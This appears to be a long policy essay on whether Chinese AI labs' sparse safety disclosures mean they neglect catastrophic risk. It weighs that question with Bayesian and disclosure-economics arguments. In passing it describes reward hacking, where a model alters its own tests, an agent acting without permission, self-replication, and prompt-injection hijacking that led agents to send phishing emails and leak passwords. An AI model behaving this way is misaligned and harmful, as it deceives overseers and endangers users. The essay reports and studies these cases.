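In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary domestic safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They pledged, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models before release. A company can do both without disclosing anything to the public. China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted these commitments. The panel behind the AI Safety Index gave Chinese companies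 a little credit for signing such pledges, though one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

The alliance later organised a second round of signing, and DeepSeek was not on the list. It may have lost interest in the pledge or seen no need to sign again. Either way, outsiders have one fewer public statement to hold it to.

The AI Safety Index found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in evidence up to 3 June 2026, and it doesn't cover Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax or Tencent. It is less certain whether any leading Chinese company had published one by December. The best-known safety announcements after 3 June were a delayed release, a change to one model and a new department. These aren't frameworks, because the companies didn't say publicly in advance which test results would lead them to act.

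### What counts as a safety evaluation

Labenz says that five companies in ten publish safety evaluations, which seems to clash with the three F grades for risk assessment. The figure appears to come from *State of AI Safety in China*, an annual report from Brian Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition in July. Both results can be true if the evaluations left out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

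DeepSeek's paper on R1, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, includes a safety report in its supplementary material. DeepSeek tested how R1 responds to harmful requests in many languages and how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate filtering system checked the conversation. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that people could remove a public model's protections by training it further.

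DeepSeek has published a safety evaluation and described the main weakness of its approach, which is that anyone who downloads R1 can run it without the filter. But testing whether a model refuses to discuss a weapon doesn't show how much it would help someone who got past the refusal. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure this, usually by giving the model hard technical tasks or comparing how people perform with and without its help. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for its December index after the *Nature* paper appeared, and still advised DeepSeek to publish "basic model evaluations".

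Counting the companies that have dangerous-capability evaluations would test step 1 better, and the count would probably be well below five in ten. That is a guess based on the grades, which cover only three Chinese companies.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a Chinese company publicly holding back a model over a risk of serious harm is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

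Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so presumably only the speed of the growth was a surprise. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a model to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 with a limit of six hours per task, while its predecessor had solved 39. On ExploitBench, a similar test, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and only two American models scored higher.

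These figures amount to a published evaluation of a dangerous capability, although Z.ai lists them among the model's strengths. They give outsiders a rough idea of how much GLM-5.3 could help an attacker. The card leaves out the results of the extra two weeks of safety testing and gives no threshold at which Z.ai would have held the weights back longer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any test result would have changed the release date.

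Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the licence permits commercial use and further training. The licence requires a security review only if an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue wants to offer the model to others as a service. That condition might restrain a large cloud company but not smaller users. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

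Some of Z.ai's other work is easy to misread because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reported that the company had carried out red-team tests with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu lab. These teams were looking for flaws in other people's software, whereas red-teaming in AI safety usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and have been reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. The work may make a lot of software safer, but it isn't evidence about the safeguards on GLM-5.3.

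### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

On 24 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot was dealing with a weakness that British and American tests of K3 had documented three months earlier, whether or not those tests prompted the change.

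Reducing an ability can protect an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because a refusal is usually easier to remove than a missing skill is to teach, which takes more data and effort. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let outsiders test the claim and see how long the reduction survives retraining. The announcement covered only one model and doesn't commit Moonshot to doing the same with its next one.

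ByteDance has gone furthest in naming the risks that American frameworks cover. In October, its research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. OpenAI also calls its framework "Preparedness". Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reported that the company's reasons included making AI agents safer and preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that the department was looking for ten researchers worldwide.

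Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeated a claim by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that Seed would be the first frontier lab in China with a department for advanced AI risks. Whether it would be first depends on the definition, since the AI Safety Index had already credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a second new department with a similar purpose, a top-level unit that ranks alongside Seed. The two departments and ten vacancies suggest that ByteDance intends to work on safety, but it could staff both departments fully and still not publish a policy or test result.

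DeepSeek's most recent contribution is technical work on mitigating reward hacking in AI agents, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered in October. Reward hacking happens when a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks its code. It matters for loss of control because a system that learns to pursue the score instead of the intended goal might do the same when much more is at stake. But reward hacking also makes a coding agent worse at its job, so DeepSeek has good commercial reasons to prevent it. Publishing this work is therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than delaying a product would be.

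In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped to write standards for those risks. The institute also named Z.ai, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among the companies whose leaders were speaking more explicitly about existential risk. The summer reviewers nevertheless found little evidence that Z.ai or DeepSeek was engaging with the problem. The two judgements can both be right, because the index's existential safety grades are based on strategies and research, not public statements.

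Alibaba made the fewest announcements of this kind, but the summer reviewers praised it for being open about its models' "misalignment propensity", their tendency to act against what people intend. The reviewers also judged that Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

### Which silence holds for which company

| Company | Silent about superintelligence and extreme risk? | No published policy? | No published test results? | Public step |
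|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | No, its leaders have spoken about existential risk | Yes, as of June 2026, despite its promise at Seoul | Partly; it published cyber scores, but the model card has no results from the safety tests | Delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks |
| DeepSeek | Partly; employees have spoken about frontier risks | Yes, as of June 2026 | Partly; it published tests of refusals and jailbreaks for R1 | Worked on reward hacking |
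| Alibaba | Mostly; it describes AGI as a goal, but reviewers saw little engagement with the dangers | Yes, as of June 2026 | Mostly; it disclosed some misaligned behaviour | Responded to an incident with an agent |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| ByteDance | Partly; it names weapons risks | Unclear | Unclear | Set up an alignment and preparedness department |
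| MiniMax | Unclear | Yes, as of October 2025, despite joining the Seoul commitments | Unclear | None found |

The labs are most consistently silent about policy. No company in the table whose position is known has published one. The evidence on test results is more mixed, and how silent the labs appear depends on whether a refusal test or a hacking benchmark counts. They are least consistently silent about superintelligence. At least Z.ai has discussed extreme risk, so the claim that Chinese labs never do is wrong.

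The entries marked "unclear" cover a large part of the Chinese industry. For the main audit of safety disclosure, the Future of Life Institute chose companies partly from the Arena rankings of 11 April 2026, three months before Moonshot released K3 and rose to near the top of them. The audit therefore leaves out Moonshot, whose model was the most talked-about Chinese one that summer. It also leaves out ByteDance, one of the country's largest AI developers. Because the audit grades only three Chinese companies, using its grades to describe "Chinese labs" is a generalisation from those three.

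## When does silence count as evidence of inaction?

Step 2 of the argument infers that Chinese labs do little about catastrophic risk from the fact that they publish little about it. A lab that never tests its models for dangerous capabilities has no results to publish, but a lab that runs the tests and keeps the results private looks the same from outside. How strongly silence suggests inaction depends on how often a lab that does test would say so.

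### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30 percent chance corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

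The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a lab does serious testing for catastrophic risk. Call a lab that does so careful and a lab that doesn't careless. The evidence is that the lab has published nothing on the subject, so the ratio is:

P(silence if the lab is careful) ÷ P(silence if the lab is careless)

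A lab's silence is evidence of carelessness only if careful labs are less likely than careless ones to stay silent. If both are equally likely, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the silence should change nobody's mind. The evidence is strong when careful labs almost always publish and careless ones almost never do, which puts the ratio close to zero.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an observer gives a lab a 30 percent chance of being careful before checking what it has published, and that careful labs stay silent 10 percent of the time and careless ones 90 percent. Finding that the lab is silent lowers the chance that it is careful to about 5 percent, because careless labs are nine times as likely to be silent. If the rates are instead 70 percent and 95 percent, silence lowers the chance only to 24 percent.

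Both rates changed between the two cases, but one of them accounts for nearly all of the difference in the result. The table gives the chance that a silent lab is careful, using a starting estimate of 30 percent throughout.

| How often a careful lab stays silent | If a careless lab is silent 75% of the time | If a careless lab is silent 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 30% | 15% | 12% |
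| 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 70% | 29% | 24% |
| 90% | 34% | 29% |

The answer changes a great deal down each column but only by a few points across each row, so the dispute over step 2 is mostly about how often a careful Chinese lab would stay silent. Someone who thinks labs would tell us if they were testing puts that rate near 10 percent, while someone who thinks they wouldn't tell us either way puts it near 90 percent.

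In one cell of the table, silence makes the lab look slightly better. This happens when careful labs are silent more often than careless ones, as they could be if careless labs publish reassuring documents for show. A lab can publish a policy without having run any tests, though it can't honestly publish results from tests it never ran.

The 30 percent starting point also affects the conclusion, though it doesn't change how strong the silence is as evidence. An observer who starts at 60 percent and accepts the rates of 70 and 95 percent ends up just above 50. Someone with other reasons to think Chinese labs are careless can still think so, but that conclusion then rests mainly on those reasons.

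### What philosophers require of an argument from silence

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the likelihood ratio is below 1. The common reply to arguments from silence, that it is not, goes back at least to the geologist Thomas Sheppard in 1895. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined this slogan in a 2009 paper using the example of fossils. If finding a fossil midway in form between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one has to be some evidence that they don't. That evidence may be extremely weak, because few animals fossilise and palaeontologists have searched only a little of the world's rock. If they had a 1 percent chance of finding the fossil given a common ancestor, and no chance otherwise, the ratio for finding nothing would be 0.99. The slogan is a fair warning about cases like this, where finding nothing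 is only very weak evidence.

Timothy McGrew, another philosopher, worked out what the critical probability depends on when the silent source is a historical author. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out McGrew's three questions: whether the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, whether the author would then have recorded it, and whether that record would have survived and come to the attention of historians today. Multiplying the three probabilities roughly gives the chance that historians would have a report if the event had happened.

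The product shrinks quickly. Suppose a historian starts out 50 percent confident that the event never happened. If the answer to each question is 90 percent, silence raises that figure to 79 percent. If each answer is 67 percent, silence raises it only to 59 percent.

For an AI lab, the first question is easy because a lab knows which tests it has run. The second becomes whether the lab would publish the results, and the third whether an American reader would find them, since they may be in Chinese. If both chances are 95 percent, a careful lab would seem silent about 10 percent of the time, as in the first worked example. If the lab has a one-in-three chance of publishing and the reader a 90 percent chance of finding the document, the lab would seem silent 70 percent of the time, as in the second. The damning version of step 2 therefore holds only if a careful lab would almost certainly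 publish. McGrew's product is strictly a minimum for the chance that the reader learns of the tests, because news can also arrive by another route, as the report that DeepSeek tests in private did.

Milstead examines an argument that infers one writer's silence from another's. Walter Richard Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian who catalogued what earlier writers had used, never mentions Papias referring to them. The strength of this argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If all six are 95 percent, an undecided reader's confidence in Cassels's conclusion rises from 50 percent to almost 79. If all six are 60 percent, it rises only to about 51, and Milstead concludes that such an argument would have no real force.

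American officials are often in the position of Cassels's readers, because they learn about the labs' silence from an audit or a briefing and don't search the labs' publications themselves. The AI Safety Index, for example, doesn't cover Moonshot or ByteDance, so a reader who concludes from it that they have published nothing is mistaking the auditor's silence for the companies'.

Sanford Goldberg studied the everyday version of this reasoning in a chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In the Illinois Times, he described a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had received relatively little coverage. The same reasoning does work for the Eiffel Tower, where anyone who hasn't heard that it has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing.

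Goldberg set five conditions for relying on the shortcut, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) adopts them in condensed form. The conditions are that a source on the subject exists, the source covers it reliably, enough time has passed for a report to appear, no report has appeared, and the listener is in a position to receive one.

The condition about time has mattered in DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek published its tests of how R1 handles harmful requests eight months after it released the model. An observer who decided before then that DeepSeek had never run such tests may have been wrong, although the publication date doesn't show when DeepSeek ran them. Delay is a much less plausible explanation for the continued lack of a published study of how far R1 could help someone build a weapon. The model is now almost two years old, so DeepSeek has had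 time to publish one if it meant to.

Reliable coverage is the condition that Chinese labs most clearly fail to meet. Pedersen and Kallestrup show that lacking good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it when a source is so thorough that, for nearly every claim in its field, a listener has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. An official register of licensed banks comes close to this standard, so a customer can safely treat an unlisted bank as unlicensed. But nobody keeps a public register of the dangerous-capability tests that Chinese labs run.

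Silence can be stronger evidence of inaction when a company has promised to publish. Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, and a careful company is more likely to publish if it has promised to. Suppose a careful signatory would miss the deadline 40 percent of the time and a careless one 90 percent. The missing framework would then lower the chance that Z.ai is careful from 30 percent to 16 percent. DeepSeek made no such promise, so its missing framework should count for less. An observer would also have to weigh Z.ai's later actions, including its decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it tested them, which counts in the company's favour.

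### Why companies with good results should speak

Economists have an argument for reading silence much more harshly. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models of sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. Both concluded that nearly every seller will disclose the quality, and that buyers are right to assume the worst about any who don't.

Suppose five labs have each tested how well their models resist misuse, and their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each lab knows its own score. Customers know that every lab has a score, and will pay more for a model they think is safe. Publishing a score costs nothing, and no lab can fake its score.

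1. If all five labs stay silent, customers assume that each has the average score of 3. The labs with 4 and 5 can do better than that by publishing, so they publish.
2. Customers now know that the silent labs have scores of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The lab with 3 publishes.
3. The average among the silent labs falls to 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes.
4. Only the lab with 1 is left, and customers can work out its score without seeing it.

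Economists call this process unravelling. If it described AI labs well, a careful lab with good results would almost never be silent, and even the 10 percent in the first worked example would be too high.

But the model assumes that every lab has run the tests, so customers can infer from a lab's silence only that it scored badly. The claim in Step 2 is that the labs do little testing at all. The model would support that claim only if the scores measured how thoroughly each lab tests. The most thorough lab would then announce its score, followed by the next most thorough, until only labs that do no testing stayed silent.

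That version is coherent, but effort is hard to prove. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights, outsiders can test how well their models resist misuse, as government testers have done. But they can't check in the same way whether the company ran those tests before release, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. If customers can't tell whether a report of careful testing is true, they have little reason to reward it, so the first lab has little reason to publish one.

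*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on markets such as health care, education and finance and found that unravelling, in which buyers' suspicion of silence pushes sellers to disclose, often fails to happen. Governments have responded by making disclosure compulsory, as with nutrition labels on food, and industries have set up certifiers. In 1894, American fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and published the results so that good manufacturers could set themselves apart. AI labs probably can't be relied on to disclose voluntarily either.

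### Where the unravelling stops

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early when disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs each lab in the example the equivalent of 1.2 points. The lab with 5 still gains by publishing, because it keeps 3.8 and customers would otherwise assume 3. The average among the silent labs is then 2.5, so the lab with 4 also gains, keeping 2.8. The average falls to 2. The lab with 3 would keep only 1.8 if it published, so it stays quiet, and customers can't tell it from the labs with 1 and 2. If the cost rises to 2.2 points, even the safest lab prefers silence, so no lab publishes and customers learn nothing from silence.

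The cost of disclosure can include lost earnings as well as the expense of producing a document. In the accounting paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) defines proprietary information as anything whose release could alter the firm's future earnings. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks could easily qualify, because publishing it might bring in a regulator, frighten a corporate customer or show criminals what the model is good for. But the cost can't be prohibitive for every company and every result, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores.

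Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold information even when revealing it wouldn't hurt the business. Managers often have forecasts of annual earnings whose release would move the share price without changing what the company goes on to earn. Dye argued that outsiders can't be sure a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for a manager without one.

Suppose the example has five more labs that have run no tests and can't prove that they haven't. Customers would value these labs at 3 on average, and publishing is free again. The labs with scores of 5, 4 and 3 publish. The seven silent labs are the five without scores and the two with scores of 1 and 2, so their average value is about 2.6. The lab with a score of 2 now does better by staying silent, and the unravelling stops.

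This exception helps Chinese labs less than it helps managers, because a manager without a forecast has done nothing wrong, while a lab without test results may have failed to test, which is the inaction alleged in step 2. In Dye's version, the silent labs either never tested or tested and disliked what they found, and neither group is reassuring. The cost of disclosure is a better defence, because under Verrecchia's assumptions a lab that has tested thoroughly and has good results may still say nothing.

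*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) combines the two exceptions. The manager in its model discloses news only if it is favourable enough, and the investors have information of their own. Contrary to the usual intuition, making more information public can lead the manager to disclose more. It is uncertain whether this carries over from the stock market to AI. If it does, tests published by governments could lead the labs to disclose more instead of making their own reports redundant. Moonshot's announcement, after the government tests of K3, that it had curbed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may be an example.

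### How people read silence in an experiment

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. Under full unravelling, every sender with a number above 1 would show it, and every receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

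Senders showed high numbers but held back low ones. How much they held back depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. When a sender showed nothing, many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high, unless they played repeatedly and learned the number after each round.

The experiment shows that people underreact to silence when it really is bad news, but it can't show that they underreact when a silent party may have a good excuse. In the game, the sender always had a number and could always show it for free. Dye and Verrecchia relaxed those two conditions, and both are in doubt for Chinese labs. An American who distrusts DeepSeek therefore can't rely on the experiment to show that people give silent Chinese labs too much credit.

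The senders withheld more when they expected their audience not to hold it against them. Chinese labs have good reason to expect the same, because American companies have adopted their models for customer service and coding without waiting for a safety framework. If silence loses a lab few customers, even a careful lab gains little by breaking it, so careful labs are more likely to stay silent.

### Why a careful Chinese lab might say nothing

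People probably expect a careful lab to publish because they have watched American companies, which work under different pressures. Investors and the public reward those companies for publishing, and a large developer that published nothing might be breaking California's SB 53. A Chinese lab may fear that a frank report would alarm its regulators or customers, or it may think that setting safety standards is the state's job. Madsen and Yousefi, who study cases in which people fail to deny unflattering claims, suggest that silence often reflects conflicting motives. A lab might want to reassure buyers abroad but avoid drawing officials' attention at home. Each of these possibilities would make a careful lab more likely to stay silent, which would make silence weaker evidence of inaction.

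The labs may also be silent because they employ few people who think about catastrophic risk. This explains the silence equally well, but it supports step 2, because a lab with so few people working on the problem is probably doing little about it. An explanation for the silence helps the labs only if it would also apply to a lab that tests for these risks.

DeepSeek's long technical reports are a reason to think the rate of silence among careful labs is fairly low, because a company that already explains its training methods in detail could add a few pages on weapons with little extra work. Fear of the authorities can't fully explain the silence either, since DeepSeek published its warning about R1 and explosives. But Z.ai left the results of its two weeks of safety tests on GLM-5.3 out of the model card, so at least one Chinese lab has run such tests and kept the results to itself.

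For test results, it seems more plausible that careful labs are silent 50 to 80 percent of the time than 10 percent, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. If careless labs are silent 95 percent of the time, silence would lower the chance that a lab is careful from 30 percent to between 18 and 27 percent. That is a real reduction, so people are wrong to dismiss the silence altogether. But most of the doubt about such a lab was already in the 30 percent starting estimate.

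### Counting the silence of several labs

Silence from three labs counts as three separate pieces of evidence only if each lab decided independently what to publish. In that case, for the claim that China's leading labs are generally careful, again with a 30 percent starting point and rates of 70 and 95 percent, the observer could multiply the odds by 0.74 for each silent lab. Three silent labs would bring the probability down to about 15 percent.

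However, the labs don't decide independently whether to publish, because they answer to the same regulators, compete for many of the same customers and watch what the others publish. If those pressures keep one careful lab quiet, they will probably keep the next one quiet too. In the extreme case, the second and third silences add no evidence and the figure stays at 24 percent. Citing both the missing documents and an auditor's F for not disclosing them also counts the same silence twice.

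Researchers could directly estimate the crucial rate, which is how often Chinese labs that test for dangerous capabilities publish anything about it. They would need evidence of which labs test from sources such as employees, outside testers and regulators, and could then count how many of those labs had published. Z.ai's case can't provide the estimate, because outsiders know about its two weeks of testing only from its own announcement, and a sample drawn from announcements would leave out any lab that tested and told nobody. Once researchers had independent evidence about a particular lab, they would no longer need to infer anything from its silence.

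## What do Chinese labs do that they do not publish?

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most advanced AI, without publishing the results. If the report is true, DeepSeek was doing at least some of the safety work that its silence suggested it wasn't doing. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but other evidence doesn't depend on what the labs choose to announce. Regulators require some tests, Chinese institutes run others, and anyone can examine the models that the labs release.

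### Reports from inside the companies

Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* summarised the newspaper's report that DeepSeek had assessed risks to public safety and social stability. The scope and timing of the assessment were unknown, and attempts to get a comment from the company failed. Chinese officials often use "social stability" to mean the absence of unrest, so part of the assessment may have been political. A weak source, a repost on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, attributes the news to a single person and adds that the tests focused on cyberattacks and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines. This detail is important because such tests would be dangerous-capability evaluations, unlike DeepSeek's published tests of R1's refusals.

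The person who spoke to the newspaper may have seen the tests, or may have wanted DeepSeek to look responsible. A leak lets a company get some credit without giving regulators a document. Still, there is a plausible motive for keeping real tests secret. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money, while in China a model that looks risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors.

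A researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper on Chinese AI regulation, and who wants Chinese labs to publish safety policies, put the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art dangerous-capability evaluations at less than one in five. The researcher objected to DeepSeek's secrecy even if it does run them. DeepSeek had released the weights of a later model, V3.2, without documenting any safety testing.

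The newspaper and the researcher could both be right. DeepSeek might have run a few public benchmarks for hacking and self-replication, which would count as evaluating frontier risks but would fall far short of the state of the art. DeepSeek seems more likely than not to have run some tests of this kind, but they are unlikely to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Nathan Labenz said on Cognitive Revolution that during his trip in July 2026 he met senior staff of a large Chinese technology company, including its general counsel and its heads of communications and AI security. They insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. They also had an AI agent that read American discussions of AI safety and sent them a daily report.

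Labenz does not name the executives or their company, so readers cannot ask the company for its test results. The executives had an obvious reason to reassure an American podcaster, and even if they do care about a risk, they may not test for it. Labenz describes himself as generally conciliatory towards China. He paid for his own flights and hotels, though Anthropic sponsors his podcast.

His account of the start-ups deserves more weight because it goes against his case. He got the impression that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work, while most start-ups were simply racing to catch up. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, the companies Americans mostly have in mind, are all closer to the start-ups he describes.

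Labenz also suggested that a start-up might justify doing little about safety by pointing to earlier releases. If OpenAI released a similarly capable model a year ago and nothing terrible happened, another one should add little danger. He thinks Meta reasoned this way about its open-weight Llama models. This reasoning only works if people could use the earlier model on similar terms. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A year without disaster under those restrictions is little evidence of what would happen if anyone could download the weights. The start-ups also now lag by less than a year, so they have less time to learn from other companies' experience.

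Organisation charts may also be evidence of unpublished safety work, though department names can mislead. ByteDance's new AI data and safety department grew out of a data team set up in 2023. The work TechNode describes is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. It does not include testing for weapons or loss-of-control risks, so this department is much weaker evidence than the alignment and preparedness department ByteDance set up in October.

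### What regulators make companies test

Chinese law requires labs to do a great deal of testing that the public never sees. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company goes through a provincial review and then a national one. The CAC keeps a register of the services it has approved. The rules require companies to filter their training data and to test their models against a list of 31 risks, most of them about content. According to Labenz, companies are in contact with the regulator every week and sometimes every day.

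Much of this testing is political. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says that a substantial part of the CAC's tests check for conformity with the Communist Party's own definitions of safety. It was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who has argued that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Americans do. A July 2026 report on digital rights by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites research that found that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. These standards classify content that departs from Party-approved narratives as a security risk.

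Other rules address harms that Western regulators would recognise. In July 2026, China began enforcing rules on companion chatbots that include measures against addiction and a ban on use by minors. Platforms that host these chatbots must submit a security assessment if they have more than 100,000 monthly users, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. These harms are serious but have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

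The compulsory tests probably don't cover catastrophic risk systematically. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Zhang said the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A lab might therefore report a dangerous result only to officials. A draft law on cybercrime would go a little further by requiring companies to monitor for the bulk generation of malicious code.

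The rules also apply to services rather than to models. When Labenz asked Chinese apps sensitive questions, an answer sometimes began to appear and then vanished because a separate filter had blocked the model's output. People who download the weights don't get the filter. Several people told Labenz that this matters little because the newest models are so big. Someone in a mental-health crisis won't be running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on a laptop, but a criminal group or a government could rent the necessary hardware.

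One American test fits the idea that companies focus on what their regulator checks. In November 2025, CAISI measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Some of the difference may come from the model's Chinese training text, much of which reflects official views. But if Moonshot deliberately tuned the model to agree, it did so mainly in the language that Chinese regulators care about most.

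The content rules therefore make one excuse for step 2 less believable, that companies lack the means to test. Companies that can test a chatbot against 31 risks already have staff, test questions and procedures for checking a model before launch. If they don't test whether a model helps with weapons, the more likely reason is that nobody has made them.

### Voluntary tests by Chinese institutes

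Companies can also submit their models for voluntary assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included the categories "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to loss of control, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. By early 2025, CAICT's regular update covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, took this as a sign that the programme was shrinking, but later found that he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models.

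CAICT released the results of those tests in July 2025. They covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT classed one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results. But only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high.

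In another test, the rate at which an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT finds serious weaknesses and reports them, but usually without naming the company. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek could have learned of problems in their models without having to explain publicly how they responded.

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The programme includes automated tests of AI agents and safety tests of coding models and AI smartphones. Taking part is evidence that a company does some testing, but it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a certificate for a coding model doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

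The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a leading commercial developer, tests other developers' models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. In its first round, in 2025, it tested for seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, and found no model over a red line. Its update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control.

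Chang and Hsiao report that the laboratory singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 when it warned in its research that AI systems might copy themselves without human oversight. So DeepSeek almost certainly knew about the risk by late 2025, even if it had never run its own tests.

### American tests of released models

A released model contains evidence of the work that went into it. If a developer carefully trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, outsiders should be able to detect this even if the developer published nothing.

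CAISI made the best-known attempt with DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests measured hijacking, in which an AI agent working for a user reads material containing hidden malicious instructions and follows them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

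DeepSeek's V3.1, released about three months after R1-0528, was no more secure. A company working hard on these weaknesses would normally make some progress between releases.

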